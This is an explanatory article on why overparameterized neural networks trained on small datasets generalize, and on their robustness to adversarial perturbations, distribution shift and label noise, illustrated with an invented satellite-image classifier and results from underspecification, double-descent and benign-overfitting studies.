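# Generalization and robustness in overparameterized models trained on small datasets

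## More parameters than examples, and the kinds of robustness

An overparameterized model has enough parameters, or adjustable numbers, to fit every training example exactly. Most modern neural networks are overparameterized when the dataset is small, which here means tens to a few thousand labelled examples. Such models often predict new cases well. Robustness is a separate property, and it concerns whether predictions hold up when an input changes slightly, when some training labels are wrong, or when one training example is very odd.

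Suppose a surveying office has an image classifier that sorts satellite pictures into ten kinds of land cover. It has 11 million parameters and was trained on 500 labelled pictures, which is 22,000 parameters per picture, and it gets 90% of new pictures right. The office is invented, but the numbers are realistic. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50, a standard network roughly twice that size, on 500 pictures from the EuroSAT satellite collection, with no other data, and reached 90.58%.

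The office can infer from the 90% accuracy that about one picture in ten will get a wrong label, provided that future pictures resemble the ones it tested on. It can't infer how well the classifier would handle haze or a noisy sensor. It also can't rule out that someone could make the classifier label a forest as a lake by changing a picture too slightly for the eye to notice, or that two wrong labels among the 500 would have produced a noticeably different classifier.

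### Held-out error

The 500 pictures are the training set. To measure performance on new pictures the office needs a held-out set: further labelled pictures that play no part in training or in the choice of settings. The error on that set estimates the standard risk,

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

In words, the standard risk R of a model h is the expected value 𝔼, over inputs x and labels y drawn from the distribution D, of the loss ℓ between the model's prediction h(x) and the label y. For classification, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R is the probability of a mistake. Since nobody knows D, R has to be estimated from a held-out set, and a larger set gives a more precise estimate. Brigato and colleagues tested on 19,500 EuroSAT pictures, which gives a 90% score a sampling error of about ±0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.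 With only 100 test pictures, the error would be about ±6 points.

Overlap between the training and test sets also distorts the estimate. In CIFAR-10, a popular dataset of small photographs in ten classes, about 3.3% of the test pictures duplicate training pictures. A model can classify these correctly through memorisation, which means predicting an example's label correctly only because that example was in the training set. The benchmark of Brigato and colleagues therefore uses a cleaned version, ciFAIR-10.

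The generalization gap is the difference between the standard risk and the error on the training set. A model that interpolates fits the training data exactly or almost exactly, including wrong labels. Its training error is zero, so its gap equals its standard risk. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude that no theorem guaranteeing a shrinking gap can cover such a model when the data has label noise (wrong labels, whether from random flips or human mistakes). Label noise sets a minimum on the measured error of any classifier. If 5% of labels are random mistakes, even the ideal classifier disagrees with 5% of the held-out labels, so an interpolating model's gap stays at 5 points or more, however many examples it trains on.

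### Why exact fitting looked dangerous

Statisticians had good reason to expect that fitting the training data exactly would ruin prediction. A class of models that can fit any labels can also fit meaningless ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a real pattern. By contrast, if the class is simple enough, classical learning theory guarantees that training error is very probably close to the standard risk. For these reasons, textbooks advise stopping short of an exact fit.

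Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that neural networks are far from simple in this sense. They trained a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. It fitted all of them and got 85.75% of the test photographs right. Then they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again. The network again fitted every label, which it could do only by memorising them, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing.

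Fitting arbitrary labels takes relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that can reproduce any labelling of n examples, with d input values each, using 2n + d parameters. A EuroSAT picture has 64 × 64 pixels in 13 spectral bands, or 53,248 values, so about 54,000 parameters would be enough for the office's 500 pictures. The office's classifier has about two hundred times as many. These results are consistent with the classical theorems, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because the theorems guarantee a small generalization gap for simple model classes but don't determine the gap for other classes.

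As a model grows, its test error often follows a curve called double descent. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again, typically below its earlier minimum. At the threshold, the model has no spare capacity, so fitting every noisy label distorts it. Far beyond the threshold, many exact fits exist, and the usual training methods tend to find a smooth one. For networks, the threshold was near the number of examples times the number of classes, which would be 5,000 parameters for the office. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that larger models do not always generalize better, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*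 (2026) still describes a complete theory as elusive.

In linear models, the smooth fit is the minimum-norm interpolator, the parameter setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent reaches it if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity in an individual model to good prediction, so preferring it amounts to an assumption about the problem. The assumption sometimes holds. Under particular conditions, a model can fit noisy data exactly and still have held-out error close to the best achievable, which theorists call benign overfitting. They call the worse outcomes tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

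Regularization steers training away from extreme fits. Weight decay penalises large weights, for example, and data augmentation adds shifted or mirrored copies of the pictures. With 50,000 photographs, weight decay and random cropping together gave the Inception network a modest improvement in accuracy, from 85.75% to 89.05%. With 500, the settings matter more. On ciFAIR-10, Brigato and colleagues got 46.52% with the learning rate and weight decay usually used for large datasets, and 55.18% after a careful search. Across their benchmark, such searches selected weight decay up to a hundred times stronger than usual. The searches also changed the learning rate and batch size, so part of the gain may have come from those.

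The result probably also depends on which pictures are drawn. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) reported 58.22% for the same tuned network on a single draw of 500 pictures. The later 55.18% is an average over three draws.

### When the disturbance enters

A disturbance can reach a classifier through its training data or through the inputs it receives afterwards.

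In the training data it takes the form of wrong labels or outliers. An outlier is an example far from the rest in its input, its label or both. It may be an error, say a picture of cloud under the label "river", or a rare but valid case, such as the only salt lake in the set. Robustness during training means that the learned model changes little. To check it, one has to train at least twice, with the disturbance and without, and compare the results. (For the salt lake, little change is a mixed blessing, since a model that ignores its only example will probably get the next salt lake wrong.)

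Uniform stability, a formal version of the idea, measures how much replacing a single example can change the outcome of training. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that networks are not uniformly stable after many passes over the data. This is unsurprising for models that interpolate their training data. If the office relabels one forest picture as "river" and trains until the fit is exact, the classifier will answer "river" for that picture. An interpolating model can at best confine the error to that picture and similar ones.

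At test time the model is fixed and only the input changes. Robustness now means that the prediction changes little, which can be checked with a single trained model. A random perturbation, such as sensor noise or blur, does not depend on the model. An adversarial perturbation is the change, within a stated size limit, that harms the model's prediction most. In a linear model with d inputs, a random change of a given length typically moves the output about 1/√d as much as the worst change of that length. For pictures with 53,248 values each, the worst change moves the output about 230 times as much as a typical random one. A classifier that tolerates sensor noise very well may therefore still fail against an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

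### Adversarial risk

A classifier that answers "forest" to everything never changes its prediction and is useless. The usual measure of adversarial robustness therefore counts mistakes rather than changes:

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In words, the adversarial risk R-epsilon of a model h is the expected value, over inputs x and labels y from the distribution D, of the largest loss ℓ that an adversary can cause by adding a perturbation δ (delta) of size at most ε (epsilon) to the input. The double bars denote the size of δ, which might be measured as its overall length or as the largest change to any single pixel value. A figure for adversarial risk means little without both the measure and ε. The label y stays fixed, so ε has to be small enough that a perturbed image of a forest still shows a forest.

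When ε = 0, the only allowed perturbation is δ = 0, so the adversarial risk R₀(h) equals the standard risk R(h). For any larger ε, δ = 0 is still allowed, so adversarial risk is never below standard risk. It can only stay the same or increase as ε grows. Replacing the maximum over δ with an average over random δ gives the risk under random perturbations, which cannot exceed the adversarial risk if the noise stays within the same limit.

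With the 0-or-1 loss, the formula counts the inputs that the model gets wrong plus those that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer is wrong. If 10% of the office's pictures fall in the first group and 60% in the second, held-out accuracy is 90% and accuracy under attack is 30%. Another classifier with the same 10% error rate might have only 5% of the pictures in the second group, so its accuracy under attack would be 85%. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these two classifiers. This is a case of underspecification, in which the data and the training procedure admit many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

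Adversarial training targets the second group by training on worst-case perturbed versions of the examples instead of the originals. Some theoretical work uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, as a proxy for adversarial robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) directly bounds the adversarial risk of interpolating models.

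### Small compared with what

The ratio of parameters to examples affects whether a model can interpolate, or fit its training data exactly, and how many different exact fits are possible. The model's builder can set the number of parameters freely.

The ratio of input values to examples depends on the sensor and the labelling budget, and it affects how much of the input space the data leave unexplored. Five hundred pictures span at most 500 of the 53,248 independent directions in which a EuroSAT picture can vary. In a linear model, the data don't constrain the weights in the remaining directions, so those weights depend only on the training procedure.

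Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, work through a linear case with no label noise, one informative direction and 50,000 uninformative ones. The informative direction has 100 times the variance of any other. On a scale where always answering zero has a test error of 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of about 0.83 when trained on 50 examples, 0.2525 on 500 and about 0.009 on 5,000. In all three cases, the model has more parameters than examples and fits the examples perfectly. Low sensitivity to an adversary takes even more examples, because an adversary can exploit the weight the model still places on uninformative directions, which has little effect on a random test input.

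The number of input values is a crude guide, though, because extra inputs hurt when they are uninformative. EuroSAT has about 106 input values per training example in the 500-picture benchmark and ciFAIR-10 has 6, yet the tuned networks scored 90.58% on EuroSAT and 55.18% on ciFAIR-10. In a side experiment on a smaller EuroSAT subset, Brigato and colleagues found that using all 13 spectral bands gave 9.5% higher accuracy than using red, green and blue alone, presumably because the extra bands carry information about land cover.

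Much of the theory concerns linear models with one weight per input feature, where the ratio of parameters to examples equals the ratio of input features to examples. In a neural network the two ratios can differ. The office could double its network's parameters without changing how much of the input space its 500 pictures cover. A theorem that extra parameters help or harm robustness in such a linear model may therefore describe the effect of extra input features.

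## Whether equally accurate models are equally robust

Two models with the same held-out accuracy can differ widely in robustness, even if the same program trained both on the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained many copies of a model and changed only the random seed, which for a neural network mainly determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Then they put the copies through stress tests, which measure behaviour that the held-out set does not cover.

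One group of image classifiers had 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained on the roughly 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. ImageNet is not a small dataset, but the network still has about 20 parameters per photograph. A second group had 30 copies of a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT). All 30 started from the same weights, pretrained on about 300 million pictures, and differed only in the random choices of their final training on ImageNet.

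The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, in percentage points. Brightness, motion blur, contrast and pixelation are synthetic corruptions of the ImageNet test photographs, each at the benchmark's strongest level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | 50 ResNet-50 copies | 30 BiT copies |
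|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on unaltered photographs, but the standard deviation of their scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. The average score on pixelated photographs is only 19.7%, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies should be about 11 points apart. Scores differ little between copies when the brightness is changed, so the spread depends heavily on how the photographs are altered.

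Held-out accuracy predicted poorly which copies were robust. For every corruption, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under that corruption included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with held-out accuracy (1 if both tests put the copies in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47). It was 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71), so BiT copies with higher held-out accuracy tended to do better on ObjectNet.

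Differences in held-out accuracy between training seeds are probably an accident of which test pictures the researchers used. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports seeds whose test accuracy differs by more than a point and argues that almost none of the difference reflects a better network. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that the small differences on ImageNet were about what randomly distributed errors would produce. But the differences on ObjectNet were too large for that explanation (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50). Chance is even less likely to explain the pixelation result, because a 20% score on 50,000 test pictures has a sampling error of only about 0.2 points.

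The copies also make different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the classes shared with ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns outside photography, including in fine-tuned language models. Ten copies of a classifier for eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The comparison used only 287 images, but the difference was still significant in a test that allowed for the small sample (p = 0.007). In genomics, they built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that used different but closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors were about equally accurate for British patients, and their ranking on those patients correlated only weakly with their ranking on other patients (0.135).

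### Why the seed can matter

A model with two weights can show the mechanism. Suppose a satellite has two sensors that always give the same reading x, and the quantity to predict is also x. The model multiplies the first reading by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the results. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the training data exactly. The held-out data come from the same satellite, so every such pair predicts them exactly too.

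Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because both multiply the same reading, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant during training. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training from (0.8, −0.4) ends at (1.1, −0.1). The two models have the same held-out accuracy, but if the second sensor fails and reads zero, the first model predicts half the true value, while the second is only 10% too high.

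In a neural network, the order of the training examples can have a similar effect. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two shapes match. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the examples varied. In the two set-ups that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on unfamiliar kinds of shapes, but one or two did much worse on every unfamiliar kind.

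D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network mathematically. Its first layer keeps its random initial weights, and its second layer is the minimum-norm interpolator whenever there are more neurons than examples. In the limit of many examples, neurons and input dimensions, two such networks with different random first layers have the same held-out error, but their predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift of all inputs can then roughly triple the first network's error while barely affecting the second's. The second network is vulnerable to a different shift, so an adversary who knew both networks could harm each about equally. The two networks therefore have about the same adversarial risk, although their errors can differ greatly under the same shift.

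Architecture also matters. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, made 10,000 artificial training images with two channels, either of which was enough to determine the label. After training, they blanked one channel at a time to see which one the network had used. ResNet-18 often used only one channel. This was usually the one whose informative pattern lay in a direction to which untrained networks of its type respond strongly, even if the other channel's pattern was twice as large. A plain fully connected network used both channels and relied more on the larger pattern.

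In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues sorted the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into two groups and added an artificial channel to them. A simple linear rule on the new channel could separate the groups. The fully connected network always used that rule. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the older LeNet, did not use the channel when its pattern lay in a direction to which they respond weakly, and relied on the photographs instead. This lowered their test accuracy, so the networks were not all equally accurate. The experiment still shows that training does not always find the simplest or the most accurate rule available.

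*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison at equal accuracy. It used PACS, a dataset of about 10,000 pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 96.46% and 96.49% accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles, but 82.83% and 89.20% in a style absent from training. The gap of more than six points between the models in the unseen style is much larger than the variation between seeds (1.32 points for ResNet-50 and 0.52 for ResNet-152), although each figure comes from only three runs.

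### Solutions that changing the seed does not find

Retraining with new seeds can miss most of the available solutions. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) built collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures indicated the label in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets. Networks trained normally scored 99.8% when the digit was informative and 50%, no better than guessing, when the house number or the vehicle was.

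Teney and colleagues then trained eight networks together, with a penalty that pushed them to respond to different features of the image. A second penalty discouraged them from responding to changes that are rare in natural pictures, such as changes in single pixels. After some further training, the best network on each test set scored 99.7% for digits, 90.9% for house numbers, 81.4% for clothing and 67.4% for vehicles. These networks may not have been equally accurate on ordinary held-out collages. Even a network trained directly on the vehicle test reached only 68.6%, so a network that used only the vehicle would have been less accurate on those collages. The results show that ordinary training can ignore much of the usable information in an image.

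The same method gave more direct evidence on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of microscope images. The group kept an existing network fixed and retrained a linear classifier on top of it. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at a hospital absent from the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds. With the two penalties, the best of 12 classifiers reached 81.6%, but accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict which classifiers would do well elsewhere. Picking the best one required labelled images from the new hospital, although fewer than 1,000 would have been enough. The seed barely affected ordinary training because fitting a linear classifier has essentially one outcome, so a small spread across seeds is weak evidence that the training data determine how a model will behave elsewhere.

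Averaging the predictions of many copies makes the result less dependent on the seed. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021), a commentary on statistician Leo Breiman's earlier description of the same problem, argues that averaging leaves the underlying ambiguity in place. When copies vary a lot on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best single copy. D'Amour recommends stating the required behaviour explicitly and using knowledge of the subject to constrain the model.

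### Accuracy on the line

Held-out accuracy can nevertheless predict performance on other data distributions very well when the models being compared differ widely in accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its held-out accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0 and one of 84% into about 1. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

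The line explained 99.7% of the variation on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, and 99.6% on the ImageNet equivalent. It explained 99.0% on images with artificial fog and 98.4% on satellite images from later years than the training data, scored on the worst-performing region. Models usually lost accuracy under these shifts, but the loss was predictable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported a similar linear pattern in how often pairs of networks agree.

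The pattern did not hold under other shifts. On Camelyon17, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital, and averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the variation. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues instead used noise with the same covariance as the images, so it varied in the same directions and proportions.

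They explain the line with a simple model. Inputs from two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ. It also moves the centres by a distance β in opposite directions along a line Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, these assumptions give

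$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{held-out}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta).$$

The first term is the straight line. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If that direction is random and independent of the classifier, the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny when the input dimension d is large.

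With α/γ = 0.7, β/(γσ) = 1 and the 53,248 input values of a EuroSAT picture, a classifier with 90% held-out accuracy gets about 81.5% under a random shift, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points. If an adversary picks the direction that harms this classifier most, the cosine becomes −1 and accuracy falls to about 46%. The straight line therefore describes shifts chosen independently of the model and can't be relied on for adversarial ones. The formula also assumes clouds that are equally wide in every direction. Real photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, which may explain why accuracy under evenly spread Gaussian noise fits the line so badly.

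The straight lines are compatible with the large differences between seeds because the lines were fitted to models whose accuracies vary widely, whereas copies of one model trained with different seeds have nearly the same held-out accuracy. Suppose that accuracy under some shift has a standard deviation of 15 points across a varied collection of models, and that individual models typically lie 1.5 points off the line. The line then explains 99% of the variation. Now take copies of one model whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If they scatter around the same line by the same 1.5 points, and each extra point of held-out accuracy corresponds to about one extra point under the shift, the correlation between their two accuracies is only about 0.07. For the surveying office, a 90% classifier is therefore likely to do better than a 70% one on next year's pictures,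 but the office can't use held-out accuracy to choose between two 90% classifiers.

How much accuracy varies between equally accurate models depends on the shift. The copies of ResNet-50, trained from different seeds, differed by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs, but by 2.4 points on pixelated images. When the spread between seeds is small, models often also fall close to a line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under the shift, since both patterns mean that the first largely determines the second.

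Under some conditions, models that are more accurate on data like the training set are less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the label. When the labels were clean, the two accuracies rose together, as usual, among networks that fitted their training data exactly. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5, networks that fitted these labels exactly showed the opposite trend. Networks that did not fit them exactly, for example because of early stopping or stronger regularization, still showed a positive trend, though a weaker one. The reversal in these experiments required both the wrong labels and the misleading clue.

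### What has followed since 2025

Recent work extends the seed experiments to other systems and other kinds of robustness. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognizer six times from the same pretrained weights on 460 hours of clearly read English, about 132,500 utterances. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that was best on the first test was worst on the second. Three runs of a system with a decoder four times as large differed by up to 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 points on the second.

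Certified robustness can vary even more. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. It contrasts these figures with a standard deviation of 0.1% in an earlier study of ImageNet accuracy. That study used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that the ten certified networks were equally accurate. Failure to certify a prediction also doesn't prove that a harmful perturbation exists, and part of the spread may reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

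Another test of robustness is whether a classifier can recognize inputs that belong to none of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that this ability rose with held-out accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Above that, the relation was slightly negative, with a rank correlation of −0.08. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods for training on mislabeled data differed widely in this ability even when their accuracies were similar. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) showed in simulations that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

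Some models' accuracy varies little with the seed. In the PACS experiments, three runs of ConvNeXt-small, a newer network than ResNet-50, had a standard deviation of 0.09 points in the training styles and 0.15 in the new style.

### Whether fewer examples widen the spread

Theory gives good reason to expect equally accurate models to differ more in robustness when they are trained on smaller datasets. Fewer examples cover less of the input space, so more of a model's behaviour depends on the random seed and the architecture.

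Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 1% of the training images (500) to 80%. All the models fell close to the same line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Smaller subsets lowered both accuracies but did not appear to make the relation between them less reliable. However, the experiment was not designed to measure variation between seeds.

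*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) observed that fine-tuned language models tend to vary more from seed to seed on smaller datasets, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found only a weak correlation of −0.25 between dataset size and that variation. Both papers measured performance on the task itself, and both compared datasets that differ in task as well as size.

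Ginjala and colleagues varied the amount of training data within a single task, with mixed results. When they went from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, the inequality in how the system treated groups of speakers differed 1.37 times as much between seeds. At 960 hours the seed had less effect on most measures, but the added recordings were also more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

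None of these studies trained many seeds on progressively smaller samples of one dataset and then compared the robustness of models with equal held-out accuracy. The claim that training on fewer examples widens the spread in robustness is therefore an inference.

More data helps only if it includes cases on which the competing solutions disagree. Further readings from the two identical sensors, however many, would not determine w₁ − w₂, but a single reading with one sensor switched off would. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neural networks learned to classify sequences of parentheses from 200,000 distinct examples. Two rules fit these examples. One requires the parentheses to nest correctly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. On sequences with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, a network that has learned the first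 rule scores 100% and one that has learned the second scores 0%.

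## What learning wrong labels does to held-out accuracy

The networks that classified parentheses trained only on correct labels. When some labels are wrong, a network's held-out accuracy also depends on when training stops. Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they fit individual wrong labels, so held-out accuracy can rise and then fall while training accuracy keeps rising.

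In *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) flipped each CIFAR-10 training label at random with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, then trained ResNet-18 for 200 passes over the data. Training and validation accuracy rose together, then both oscillated. In the last phase, training accuracy rose further while validation accuracy dropped, more sharply at higher noise levels. To test whether the wrong labels caused the drop, they continued a run with 20% noise from pass 132, leaving out every picture whose label differed from the network's current prediction. Validation accuracy then kept rising.

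### Why shared patterns come first

A linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose the surveying office has 500 pictures of forests and lakes, and 100 of them carry the wrong label. Every picture has one feature that gives its true class (+1 for forest, −1 for lake) and one quirk that no other picture has, coded as a 1 on an input of its own. The model has a weight for the class feature and a weight for each quirk, all starting at zero. All 500 pictures affect the class weight, and the 400 correct labels outweigh the 100 wrong ones. Only one picture affects each quirk weight. If gradient descent on the squared error takes very small steps, the output for a forest picture after training time t is

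$$f(t)=0.6\,(1-e^{-501t})+c\,(1-e^{-t}),$$

where a positive output means "forest", and c is 0.4 for a correctly labelled picture and −1.6 for a mislabelled one.

The first term, which comes from the class feature, is 95% complete at t = 0.006. The output for a mislabelled forest picture turns negative only at t = 0.47, after nearly 80 times as long. Between these times, the model classifies all 500 pictures correctly, including the mislabelled ones, so its accuracy against the recorded labels is 80%. By the end of training, it has fitted every label.

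Held-out accuracy depends on whether the new pictures share quirks with the training pictures. If a new picture has a quirk that the training set lacks, the model relies on the class feature alone and classifies the picture correctly, even at the end of training. If every new picture is a near-duplicate of a training picture, with the same class and quirk, held-out accuracy falls from 100% at the peak to 80% at the end.

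With 50 pictures and the same share of wrong labels, the model would start to fit wrong labels only about 8 times later than the class feature, so a small dataset leaves less time between the two. Measurements on real networks show a similar pattern. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. According to their fitted curves, reaching 95% training accuracy on 50,000 pictures takes about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones. On 3,125 pictures it takes about 34 and 59, so the ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.7. They ran each setting only once, and no training set mixed true and random labels.

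### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their held-out error changes as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. With K equally common classes, random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K.

| Type | Limit of held-out classification error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
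| Benign | The best achievable error | Networks stopped early; a vote among k nearest neighbours, with k growing like log n |
| Tempered | Above the best achievable error but below guessing | One-nearest-neighbour; networks trained until they interpolate |
| Catastrophic | The error of guessing | In the worst case, a model class just flexible enough to fit any labels |

In regression, catastrophic overfitting means the error grows without limit. Some of the benign methods, such as early stopping, don't interpolate. The categories describe how error changes as the amount of data grows, so a single result on 500 examples can't show which category applies.

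The tempered case is easy to calculate for one-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two cleanly separated classes and a fraction q of training labels are flipped at random. With enough data, the closest example almost always has the same true class as the new input, but its recorded label is wrong with probability q. The method therefore mislabels about a fraction q of new inputs, however large the dataset. With q = 0.2, its error against the true labels is about 20%, while a perfect classifier would make no errors. A majority vote among the 15 nearest neighbours would cut the error to about 0.4%, because a mistake would require at least eight wrong labels, but it would no longer fit every training label.

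Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a large ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipping varying fractions of the labels. As the training set grew, the test error of the interpolating networks levelled off above zero, and it was higher when more labels were flipped. In their classification experiments, the plot of test error against the fraction of flipped labels approached a straight line with slope one, as with one-nearest-neighbour. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped at the best point came close to zero error as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels.

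Their theory suggests that the damage is smaller when inputs vary in many directions. It concerns kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels and weights them according to a similarity function called a kernel. With the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance, and labels whose random errors have variance σ², the exact fit has an expected squared error that approaches

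$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{d}\Big)\sigma^2,$$

where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The best achievable error is σ², so exact fitting costs an extra 50% in two dimensions and 2% in fifty. Very wide networks with the common ReLU activation behave like a similar kernel. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, although simulations agreed with it.

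### Where the benign picture fails

Wen and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet, without adding label noise, for 160 passes instead of the usual 90, and the validation loss rose as the network fitted the training set more closely. The validation loss did not rise for ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10, although that network interpolated the training data. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's known labelling errors and its lower ratio of parameters to examples. The overfitting stopped when they removed ImageNet pictures whose label was not among the network's top five predictions.

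They also proved a theorem about linear classifiers for two classes whose inputs form spherical clusters. The number of input features is a fixed multiple r of the number of examples, and each label is wrong with probability ρ. With clean labels, the interpolating classifier's error goes to zero as the data grow. With noisy labels, its error stays above a fixed floor, but the error of a classifier whose training is stopped at the right moment still goes to zero. The floor may be very low, though. It is about 5 errors in a million when r = 2, ρ = 0.2 and the unspecified constant in their formula is set to 1.

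Having many parameters per training example does not prevent wrong labels from lowering a network's held-out accuracy. ResNet-18 has about 220 parameters per CIFAR-10 photograph, yet its accuracy dropped at the end of training even with only 10% of labels flipped. In the theorem, extra parameters are also extra input features, whereas widening a network adds parameters without adding input features.

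In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) extend the negative result to a broad class of smooth functions. They study functions that fit every noisy label while staying about as smooth as an exact fit allows, on data with a fixed number of dimensions. For a certain range of smoothness measures, they prove that the error of such functions exceeds the best achievable error by at least a fixed amount, however much data there is.

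The argument rests on the distance between neighbouring points, which is typically proportional to n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label takes some distance to return to the right value, so it is wrong in a region around that point whose volume is proportional to 1/n. The number of wrong labels is proportional to n, so these regions cover a constant share of the input space. They also raise adversarial risk, since a small perturbation can move a correctly classified input into one. A rougher function can confine each error to a much narrower spike, so the theorem guarantees less damage as it allows rougher functions.

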